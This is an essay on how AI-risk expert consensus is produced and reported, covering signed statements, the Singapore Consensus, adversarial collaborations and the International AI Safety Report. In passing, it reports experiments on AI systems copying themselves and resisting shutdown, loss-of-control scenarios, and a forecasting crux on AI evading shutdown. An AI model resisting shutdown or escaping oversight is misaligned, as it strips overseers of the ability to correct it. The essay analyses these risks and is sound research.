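In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures made it clear that people leading the field, as well as outsiders, worried about extinction.

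It is much harder to tell how worried the signatories were, because the statement contains no probability, date or policy. All ten members of the invented panel could have signed it, since even a 1% chance of extinction is alarming. A signature shows that a person was willing to be publicly linked with the sentence. They may believe it firmly, think it roughly right, want to help the cause, or want to be seen in good company.

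In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, published a more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at any intellectual task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again. The three company heads, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, had not signed when it came out.

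More specific wording usually attracts fewer signatures, but this alone doesn't show what those three thought. They might have opposed any ban, preferred a different kind of regulation, or worried about their investors, so we can't conclude that they no longer regarded extinction as a priority. Signatories of the 2025 statement could also have signed for different reasons. One might expect superintelligence within five years and fear that it would kill everyone, while another might think it is far off and object to companies pursuing it without public consent.

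The 2025 statement also makes "broad scientific consensus" a condition for lifting the ban, but it doesn't specify who would declare it or how much agreement would be enough. Delphi studies have no standard definition of consensus that could be used instead. A government that adopted the ban would have to choose a threshold and decide whose opinions count, and the experts would probably disagree about both.

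A more basic problem is that a list of signatories doesn't show what the people who didn't sign think. Suppose an organiser emails 1,000 researchers and 300 sign. Support among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 30%, if the other 700 all read the statement and rejected it, to 100%, if none of them opened the email but all would have signed. Some of the 700 may even have refused because they hold the signatories' view more strongly and found the wording too weak. Readers usually don't know how many people the organisers approached, so they can't calculate even the 30%.

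Surveys are better than signed statements at recording how many people didn't take part. The 2025 Delphi study on AI risks could report how many experts were emailed and how many of those completed it. The organisers of a signed statement could also publish how many people they asked, how many refused and how many never replied, and they could ask those who refused for their reasons. But organisers who want to show strong support have little incentive to publicise refusals.

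### How the Singapore Consensus was written

Singapore's government has sponsored a joint document on which technical AI safety research the world needs. Conferences there in April 2025 and May 2026 each produced an edition. The first, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), divided the research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The second (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, and came with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision.

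The first edition took shape in several steps:

1. The organisers started from existing work: the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that Bengio chairs, and 13 other sources, including research agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.
2. A planning committee of eight, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, designed a consultation draft. Five writing coordinators worked on the text, two of them from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.
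3. All the participants received the draft and could comment on it.
4. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met to discuss it.
5. The writers revised the text over several rounds, using written comments and comments from the meeting, so that it would give "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

The second edition began as an update of the first and followed much the same process. The steering committee had 14 members, and three of the seven writing coordinators were lead writers. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026.

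The Singapore meetings almost reversed the NIH arrangement. NIH kept anyone who had published on a topic off its panel, while most people at the Singapore meetings worked on AI or its governance, many of them for companies that sell it. The 2026 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Researchers could comment on whether the world should spend more on their own specialties. There may be no good alternative, because few people understand the subject well and have no stake in it. But specialists' support for their own field is weak evidence that it deserves more money.

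NIH also reserved its consensus conferences for topics with strong evidence, such as randomised trials, and held separate "State-of-the-Science" conferences where the evidence was weaker. Most of AI safety would have belonged in the second group. Song and colleagues described the science of evaluating dangerous abilities in AI models as "nascent". Readers who know the medical tradition could take "consensus" in the title to mean that the field's knowledge is more settled than it is.

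The scope also excluded AI policy research, so the Singapore Consensus doesn't cover whether to ban superintelligence. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who sat on both committees, had signed the call for a ban seven months before the 2026 meeting. A technical document can reasonably leave out a political demand, but someone who read only this one wouldn't learn that several of the people who oversaw it wanted a ban.

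Both editions list their contributors, who had to take part in the conference and the consultation to be included. Neither edition describes a step at which contributors approved the final text, so a name on the list is weaker evidence of agreement than a signature on the 2023 statement.

### Votes, counts and dissent

Solomon, in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, argues that lay people can and should examine how experts reached a consensus. The main reports of the two Singapore editions give them only part of what they would need:

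| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "broad consensus" | None | None |
| Votes or counts of support | None | None |
| Ranking of research areas | None | None, though some priorities receive special emphasis |
| Named dissent | None | None |
| Disagreement acknowledged without names | How likely a loss of control is | How to prioritise the research |

The editions don't include the comments or the writers' replies. The writers may have received strong objections and dealt with them well, but an outsider can't tell whether they did, or how much support any item had.

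Song and colleagues write that they tried to include the topics that researchers suggested. This is a natural way to keep a large group content, since adding a paragraph for one participant takes nothing obvious away from the others. But it also makes the list less of a constraint on later decisions. People who would fight over a short list may accept a long one, then disagree again when somebody has to divide the money.

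In the conclusion of the 2026 edition, for example, Bengio and colleagues report a "high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities", but concede two sentences later that "not all contributors agree on how to best *prioritize*" the research. Both can be true if the contributors agree that everything on the list matters but disagree about what matters most. For a funder, the order is usually the harder question. The conclusion doesn't identify which areas the contributors disagreed about, how many disagreed, or why.

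### Loss of control, before and after

The two editions differ most revealingly on loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was "a lack of expert consensus" on how likely this was. They quoted the International AI Safety Report on its likelihood over the next several years: "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be severe.

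From that passage, readers learn what the experts disagreed about and one group's reason, but not how large any group was. Song and colleagues then cite the 2023 extinction statement as an example, which doesn't help much, because people who think loss of control is likely and people who think it unlikely but terrible could both sign it.

The 2026 section on the same subject no longer mentions a lack of consensus. Bengio and colleagues still write that current systems aren't capable enough to cause a loss of control, and that assessing the risk involves more prediction than measurement. They add recent experiments on separate abilities that could contribute to a loss of control, such as systems copying themselves without human help and resisting shutdown. They also report "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon become something like an invasive species in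 cyberspace. They don't estimate how many scientists share these fears or mention that others found loss of control implausible a year earlier.

The experts may have moved closer together in the meantime, although the Delphi study that closed in November 2025, six months before the second meeting, found that experts still disagreed sharply about how likely various AI catastrophes were. A more mundane explanation is that the writers cut an old quotation to make room for a year of new experiments. Either way, readers of the 2026 edition no longer see the sceptics' view, even if nobody meant to remove it.

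The 2026 main report also has no entry for two areas of research on the problem that the 2025 edition covered in a single entry. One is corrigibility, which is research on making sure that an AI system lets authorised people correct it or shut it down. The other is agent foundations, the theoretical study of how idealised AI agents would reason and act. The 2026 companion report does, however, include "interruptibility" among ten principles for AI agents.

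Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much of the early work in both areas, is listed as a contributor in 2025 but not in 2026. That may be a coincidence. Bengio and colleagues explain their main additions but not why they left out these areas, so a funder can't tell whether the contributors lost faith in the research, the writers ran out of space, or nobody argued for including it.

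Revision has sometimes made doubts more visible. In 2025 Song and colleagues wrote that techniques for studying a model's internal workings "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition". A year later, Bengio and colleagues considered it unclear how much unique practical value these techniques offer. They also discuss both sides of letting anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Open release spreads power and helps safety researchers, but it lets people remove safeguards. This summarises a bitter dispute fairly, though it presents the disagreement as a trade-off and doesn't show which contributors favour which side.

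### Does the list set priorities?

A roadmap should help its readers choose. The 2026 main report covers 21 topics at its finest level of numbering. The executive summary calls three groups of priorities "critical": preventing and withstanding misuse, making downloadable models safer, and testing and controlling AI systems that may undermine oversight. This list is less selective than it sounds, because the summary refers readers to three of the report's four chapters for the misuse priority alone.

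A separate note for policymakers sorts the research under seven headings, including cyberattacks, child safety and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues describe its contents as the directions that "experts judge most urgent". The note cites 16 of the 21 topics under those headings and in a final list of recurring themes. It doesn't suggest giving any of the 16 more funding than another.

The five topics that it doesn't cite may be more informative:

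- truthfulness and honesty
- trustworthy interaction among several AI agents
- mathematical guarantees of safety
- understanding how models behave and think
- infrastructure and institutions for AI agents

Leaving a topic out of a list of urgent work is almost the same as ranking it lower. Many researchers would be surprised that the note leaves out the study of models' inner workings. But it doesn't mention the omission or give a reason for it, so they have no argument to respond to.

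The 2026 edition offers some practical guidance. Its short accounts of each topic's recent progress, advantages and difficulties help funders judge where their money could achieve something. For instance, Bengio and colleagues state that current methods for mathematical guarantees aren't practical for the most advanced systems. They sometimes indicate timing as well. They think better tests for dangerous abilities may be critical within several months, and that governments urgently need to prepare for terrorism that uses AI.

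There is another argument for breadth besides the value of backing several approaches at once. The first edition appeared when the field was changing quickly, and a broad survey can help a government that doesn't know what research exists. But according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a key goal of the 2025 meeting was "identifying and prioritising" research areas. The contributors identified many areas but did much less to prioritise them.

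### Agreement between rivals

The organisers also wanted to "demonstrate substantial consensus" and encourage researchers in different countries to work together. A ranking might have made this harder. Both editions compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because an accident can damage confidence in the whole industry.

Bengio and colleagues look for research that rivals could share without losing much. For example, a company could give its competitors a filter that removes instructions for biological weapons from training data, since no developer gains an advantage from keeping such material in its models. Governments could also develop chips that certify what kind of computation is running without revealing trade secrets, so that countries could check whether others were keeping an agreement.

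For this purpose, it matters less whether every contributor believes every sentence. If an American company wants to propose a shared system for reporting accidents, it helps to know that people from Chinese laboratories have already discussed the idea and allowed it into a joint text. Joint acceptance is weak evidence that a scientific claim is true, but it may be enough to start a negotiation. The list of contributors, which includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, is therefore one of the most valuable parts of the document.

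The weakness of this case is that people who set out to demonstrate consensus have a reason not to look too hard for disagreement. To reduce that temptation, the organisers could ask participants to privately mark each topic as a top priority, useful, a low priority or outside their knowledge, and then publish only the totals. This wouldn't embarrass anyone, because it wouldn't reveal how a Chinese official or an OpenAI employee had voted. The organisers call the Singapore Consensus a "living document" and still invite comments, so they could add such a ballot to a later edition.

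Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that contributors from only some parts of the world drafted the text, in English, and that billions of people who don't use AI had no part in the discussion. They doubt that a shortage of research is always the main problem. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and known for years how to reduce the danger, but market incentives were not enough to make companies act.

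The contributors could not commit their employers to anything. The 2025 edition states that they were giving their own views, which did not necessarily reflect those of their organisations. An engineer from one company and a professor from a rival country can both endorse sharing accident reports without either the company or the country promising to share any.

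## Can opponents write the document together?

Contributors to the Singapore Consensus disagreed about which research should come first, but readers can't tell who wanted what. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree write a paper together about their dispute.

### The procedure

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, proposed a procedure for researchers who would otherwise attack each other in print. They presented it as new, but in an *Erratum* (2001) they acknowledged that Edwin Locke had already worked in a similar way with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. The main steps are:

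1. The opponents agree what they disagree about and, if the dispute runs deep, ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter.
2. They design a first study together. Each side names results that would change its mind, at least partly, and explains in advance how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down, so that nobody can misremember it later.
3. They accept that the first study won't settle the matter, and each side may propose one more.
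4. The arbiter controls the data and resolves disagreements along the way. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other and report what happened.
5. Everyone signs one article. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions, and each side adds its own discussion, at a length fixed beforehand.
6. Everyone works to agreed deadlines, because delay breeds discord.

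The fifth step protects a minority view best, because each side writes its own pages however few supporters it has in the field.

### What the first test settled

Barbara Mellers arbitrated a dispute about a famous puzzle. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller. Kahneman explained the error by saying that people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist.

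Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording caused the error, at least in versions that asked how many women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites people who are either, and some participants may have read the question the same way. Hertwig predicted that the error would vanish with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", while Kahneman predicted that the error would remain.

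Mellers asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description. In the first experiment, the students also judged one unrelated item, high school teachers. These were the average answers:

| Description | Experiment 1: one extra item | Experiment 2: no extra items | Experiment 3: five extra items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
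| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

In the first experiment the error appeared with both phrases, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed dropping the extra item, and the error disappeared with the clearer phrase. Kahneman proposed adding five extra items and asking students to rank them all first, and the error returned. Each man's follow-up experiment supported his own view.

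Neither had foreseen that the extra items would matter so much. They now agreed that such items prompt people to compare, which makes the error more likely. Kahneman considered Hertwig's explanation "conclusively rejected" in the first and third experiments. Hertwig conceded that it mattered less there, but thought it explained the second experiment's results and might play a subtler part elsewhere. Their next step was to have participants mark on a diagram how they understood "and".

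Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work twenty years later in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the error again for Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation. They found no error for a second character, James, according to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in a database of replications. The original collaboration didn't end the dispute, but it gave later researchers a precise claim to check.

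### A seven-year test and an open letter

The Cogitate Consortium used the method on a much larger scale to compare two theories of consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory links consciousness to information being broadcast across much of the brain, including the front. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory links it to how the parts of a system affect one another, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain.

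Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe the design. Supporters of each theory and a group committed to neither agreed on the experiments, the conflicting predictions and the meaning of each result, and registered all of this in advance. Then 256 people looked at images for varying lengths of time while researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, implanted electrodes. Both theories passed some tests and failed others:

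| Theory | Results in its favour | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Areas at the back of the brain carried information about the image, and some stayed active for as long as it was visible | Areas at the back did not stay synchronised with one another |
| Global workspace | Part of the front of the brain carried information about the image, and activity there synchronised with early visual areas | The expected burst of activity when the image disappeared was mostly missing, and the front carried little information about some features of the image |

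Neither side gave up its theory. Tononi's side blamed the missing synchrony on a shortage of electrodes in the right places. Dehaene questioned whether participants had consciously noticed the moment when an image vanished. Both replies address particular failures, so other researchers can test them, for example by placing more electrodes or asking people to report when the image disappears.

The consortium had presented its first results in 2023. Relations between the camps then reached a low point, according to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that journalists were treating it as a leading theory that had survived a serious test.

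The joint paper reports which prediction failed, what its supporters say in their defence and what might settle the matter. The letter shows that 124 people were willing to publicly call a theory "pseudoscience", but not whether they all had the same fault in mind. It also invited a reply in kind, since the theory's supporters can't answer that label with an experiment.

But the letter's signatories did argue that the experiments tested predictions with no close connection to the theory's central claims, an objection the collaborators had little reason to raise themselves. Opponents who need a test for which both theories make a prediction may well end up with one that is central to neither. Researchers in another consciousness project acknowledge this danger in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*. They add that a theory's supporters may have to make extra assumptions to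 produce any prediction at all, and may then have little confidence in it.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI catastrophe

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried the approach on a dispute much like the one dividing the invented ten-expert panel. They ran the project for the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, and published it as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and, in the journal *Risk Analysis*, as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

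In April and May 2023, the organisers brought together 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in a relevant field. In an earlier tournament, all 11 had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%.

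The central question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, they also had a video call with someone from the other group, and each summarised the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

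| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released that March.

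In a final survey, each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and there may be a deeper kind of understanding that a summary doesn't test.

The groups agreed on more than the headline figures suggest. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But they differed by about four centuries on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median answer was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

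The two groups also reasoned from different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. A research programme can't easily settle this difference, but it can produce the real-world demonstrations that the sceptics said they would take seriously.

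### Which answers would change their minds?

The organisers also asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, all but one with answers due by 2030. For most questions, each person spent about ten minutes estimating how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

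Rosenberg and colleagues then paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and calculated how much each answer should narrow the gap between them. The last column gives the result for the median pair, with a minus sign where the answer should widen the gap:

| Event (by 2030 unless stated) | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% |
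| A robot controlled by AI can assemble a complex model car | 20% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% |
| AI causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | 1.6% |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | −1.6% |
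| The world economy grows by 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | −5.3% |
| The US adopts at least four of twelve proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | −7.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | −10.3% |

The shares can't be added up, because the median pair differs from row to row and nobody forecast combinations of events.

The best crux closes only about a twentieth of the gap. The median pair for this question were Blake, a sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9% (both names are aliases). If evaluators reach the alarming conclusion, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake hardly moves, so they disagree more. The gap shrinks if evaluators don't reach that conclusion, because Yael then drops to 19.4%.

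Whether the opponents should expect to converge depends on whose short-term forecast is better. If Yael is right that the alarming conclusion has a 31.5% chance, the average gap after 2030 is 22.7 points, the same as before. If Blake's figure of 15% is right, the average gap falls to about 20.9 points. The organisers used a compromise between the two forecasts, which gives an expected reduction of about one point.

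Someone with a very low estimate can't expect it to change much. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of a finding that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A crux can therefore score low even if the event would change sceptics' estimates a lot. The median sceptic would have become ten times as worried if evaluators had reached the alarming conclusion, but thought this very unlikely.

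The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's strongest cruxes were about whether researchers could make AI safe, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. For each group, the most informative question due to be answered by 2030 was whether people who shared its view would change their minds. Those people would presumably have a reason to do so, but a funder can't pay for that to happen, whereas it can pay for tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves and evade shutdown.

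### Two rival forecasts and one article

Two widely read accounts of AI's future came out in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others described AI systems that automate AI research and soon far surpass people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. The two sides first replied to each other separately. The *AI 2027* side argued against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground was hard to find.

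Five members of the two camps, however, found eleven points of agreement when they wrote together. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where some of them looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist from neither camp, wrote a first draft from conversations with the others, who rewrote it until they were satisfied.

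Much of the agreement depends on defining "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top human experts can, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps accept that AI will be a fairly normal technology before strong AGI, and that the world would not be normal if companies built and deployed strong AGI within ten years. They disagree about whether that will happen. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it any time soon.

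Where the camps accept a statement for different reasons, the article usually gives both:

| Subject | Shared position | *AI 2027* authors | *Normal Technology* authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing AI tests | AI may match human experts on most of them by 2027 or 2028 | Some of the tests are good evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores don't mean that AI can do the job |
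| Making AI share human values | Nobody has solved this, so people should treat every system as possibly unsafe | A solution is essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | A solution would help, but other controls can help manage the effects |
| AI that improves itself | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | It could bring sudden, large gains | Lack of real-world data and other obstacles could hold it back |

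This format would suit a roadmap. A minister can see that both camps want independent audits of AI companies and more technical expertise in government, but that they would probably divide a research budget differently.

Some of the agreement is weaker than it looks. "AI may match human experts by 2028" is compatible with almost any probability, as is the warning that all ten members of the invented panel would sign. The eleven points also leave out whether governments should slow AI development, which is probably the question many readers most wanted the two camps to address. Nobody in this project had to name a result that would change their mind, though the authors said they were working together on measures to show which of the two futures is arriving.

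### What has happened since

One forecasting question in Rosenberg's project was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving either the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list or the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is on both lists. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis discovered with the company's AI model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, that September.

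The answer is clearly yes, though the project's rules leave the formal ruling to a panel. Both groups had thought it unlikely. The sceptics' median forecast was 20%, which was closer than the concerned group's 10%.

By the participants' own forecasts, AI solving such a problem shouldn't change their views much. The median concerned participant expected to put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved one and at about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. Participants spent ten minutes on these answers in 2023, and people who have now seen AI solve such a problem may react quite differently.

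Earlier forecasts also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 tournament from which the project recruited its sceptics, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

The joint article makes a unanimous prediction that in early 2029 AI will still be unable to "independently discover new science". This already looks doubtful, but whether the mathematical results of 2026 refute it depends on whether mathematics counts as science and how much human help "independently" allows. A good arbiter would have made the authors define "science" and "independently".

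People can also disagree about how to score a forecast after the event. The *AI 2027* forecasters reported that progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted. A writer on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, cited this figure but argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up AI research, which by the forecasters' own estimate had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The most important crux in Rosenberg's project, on AI that evades shutdown, runs until the end of 2030.

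### Could a roadmap be written this way?

People who have finished an adversarial collaboration tend to value it. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. They reported only minor personal conflict, and more often came away with a better understanding of the problem than with a clear winner. When asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% said someone had, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. But the sample leaves out everyone whose project collapsed, so it probably makes the method seem to go more smoothly than it does.

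For a roadmap, a change of mind would be welcome but isn't necessary. A funder mainly needs to know what each camp believes and which experiments both would take seriously, and the method provides this better than a Delphi survey or a consensus statement does. (A funder could then use the cruxes to decide which research should come first.)

This method is slow. According to Cogitate Consortium's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the researchers first met in March 2018. They published seven years later. Some of the AI tests that the Singapore Consensus calls urgent need to exist within months. Rosenberg's project was much quicker, but if its medians were typical, 22 people spent roughly 1,200 hours on a single question. At that rate, the 21 topics in the Singapore Consensus would take about 25,000 hours. It makes more sense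 to reserve the method for the two or three disputes that affect the largest share of the budget. AI may reduce the work. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it to help opponents in psychology in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

A format with two sides also leaves out everyone who belongs to neither. The Cogitate researchers tested two theories of consciousness, but a 2022 review had listed 22, and a broader count in 2024 came to more than 200. The AI project's organisers looked for people who put the risk below 1% or above 10%. The median AI expert in the earlier tournament put the chance of extinction at 3%, so a typical expert would probably have qualified for neither group.

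Whoever chooses the participants largely decides what the dispute is about. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety research, paid for Rosenberg's project, and its staff recommended many of the participants who were concerned about extinction. The staff may well have picked the best defenders of that view, but a different funder might have invited people who worry about AI because of surveillance or lost jobs. The participants would then have argued about which harms count instead of how likely extinction is.

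The invented panel has the same problem. If its chair pairs the five experts who put the probability at 1% with the five who put it at 40%, they will argue about whether safety tests work. Two experts who agree on the probability but disagree about whether to spend the money on present harms would not be paired, so their disagreement would never come up.

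## Who decides what a chair-led report says about disagreement?

In an editor-led synthesis, the chair or writing team decides on every sentence, including those about the experts' disagreements, whereas in an adversarial collaboration each side writes its own pages. The most prominent editor-led synthesis in AI safety is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition so far: an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026.

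The report reviews research on general-purpose AI, which can do a wide variety of tasks. It makes no policy recommendations, so it isn't a roadmap. But the Singapore Consensus builds on it, and the 2026 edition lists gaps in the evidence that researchers could fill.

### How the writers produced the 2026 edition

Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) describe how more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition:

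1. **Planning.** Two advisers helped Bengio plan the edition between February and July 2025.
2. **Writing.** A team of over 30 people wrote the text. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers, and three others led the chapters.
3. **Early review.** Outside specialists commented on early drafts.
4. **Full review.** A combined draft went to an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated. It also went to senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton, and to reviewers from companies and civil society.
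5. **Revision.** The writers and the chair considered the comments and took them in "where appropriate".

In the last step, the people responsible for the draft decide what to do with each comment. The table of contents lists no record of the comments or replies, so an outsider can't tell how often the writers rejected a comment or why.

According to Clare and colleagues, the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, under the chair's leadership. But the edition has a disclaimer near the front that the text "does not necessarily represent" the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported the work. These statements are compatible because the writers could control the text without each agreeing with all of it. As a result, none of the many distinguished people named in the edition vouches for any particular sentence, including Bengio,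 who has "ultimate responsibility" for the whole text.

The disclaimer was blunter in earlier versions. The interim version, the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), both state that the text "does not represent" the views of any of these people. An October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), uses the same words. Taken literally, they would mean that the report did not express the views of anyone who wrote it. "Not necessarily" is probably more accurate, since most contributors presumably believe most of the text.

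### Who may dissent, and who has

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) includes the principle that the project's reports should acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagrees. Under its procedure for disputes on the Expert Advisory Panel, the chair and the secretariat first try to bring the members to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides. The members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees may have a differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

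The chair also has the final say on the report's scope, its wording and who joins the writing group. This is much more power than Warren Weaver had over the 1956 genetics panel, which voted on whether to print James Crow's table. But under the chair-led report's rules, James Neel would have had a right to put his objection in print.

Only panel members have that right. The procedure gives no equivalent to the writers or senior advisers, who include many of the best-known researchers. Several people from the dispute over *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* helped with the 2026 edition, including Sayash Kapoor as a writer, Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser and Eli Lifland as an informal reviewer. Under these rules, none of the three could have added a note saying that the text was wrong about the pace of AI progress.

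The government wrote the procedures for the 2024 and January 2025 publications, and it isn't clear whether they still applied while the second full report was being prepared. In July 2025, during that preparation, an official summary, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still stated that dissenting views "can be noted". Clare and colleagues don't mention this option in their account of the process.

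The interim version has a section called "Differing views" after its conclusion. It contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish member of the panel:

- **Tone.** Seoighe was concerned that the general tone was "excessively negative". Although the text acknowledged that the future of AI was not predetermined, its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken its influence on policymakers.
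- **Content.** Seoighe asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to cover regulatory approaches as well as technical ones. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments "a significant omission".

The tables of contents of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no such section. A panel member could still have added a footnote, which a table of contents wouldn't show. If nobody did, the members may have been satisfied or preferred to settle objections in private. Governments had nominated most of them, so a public objection can look like a diplomatic statement.

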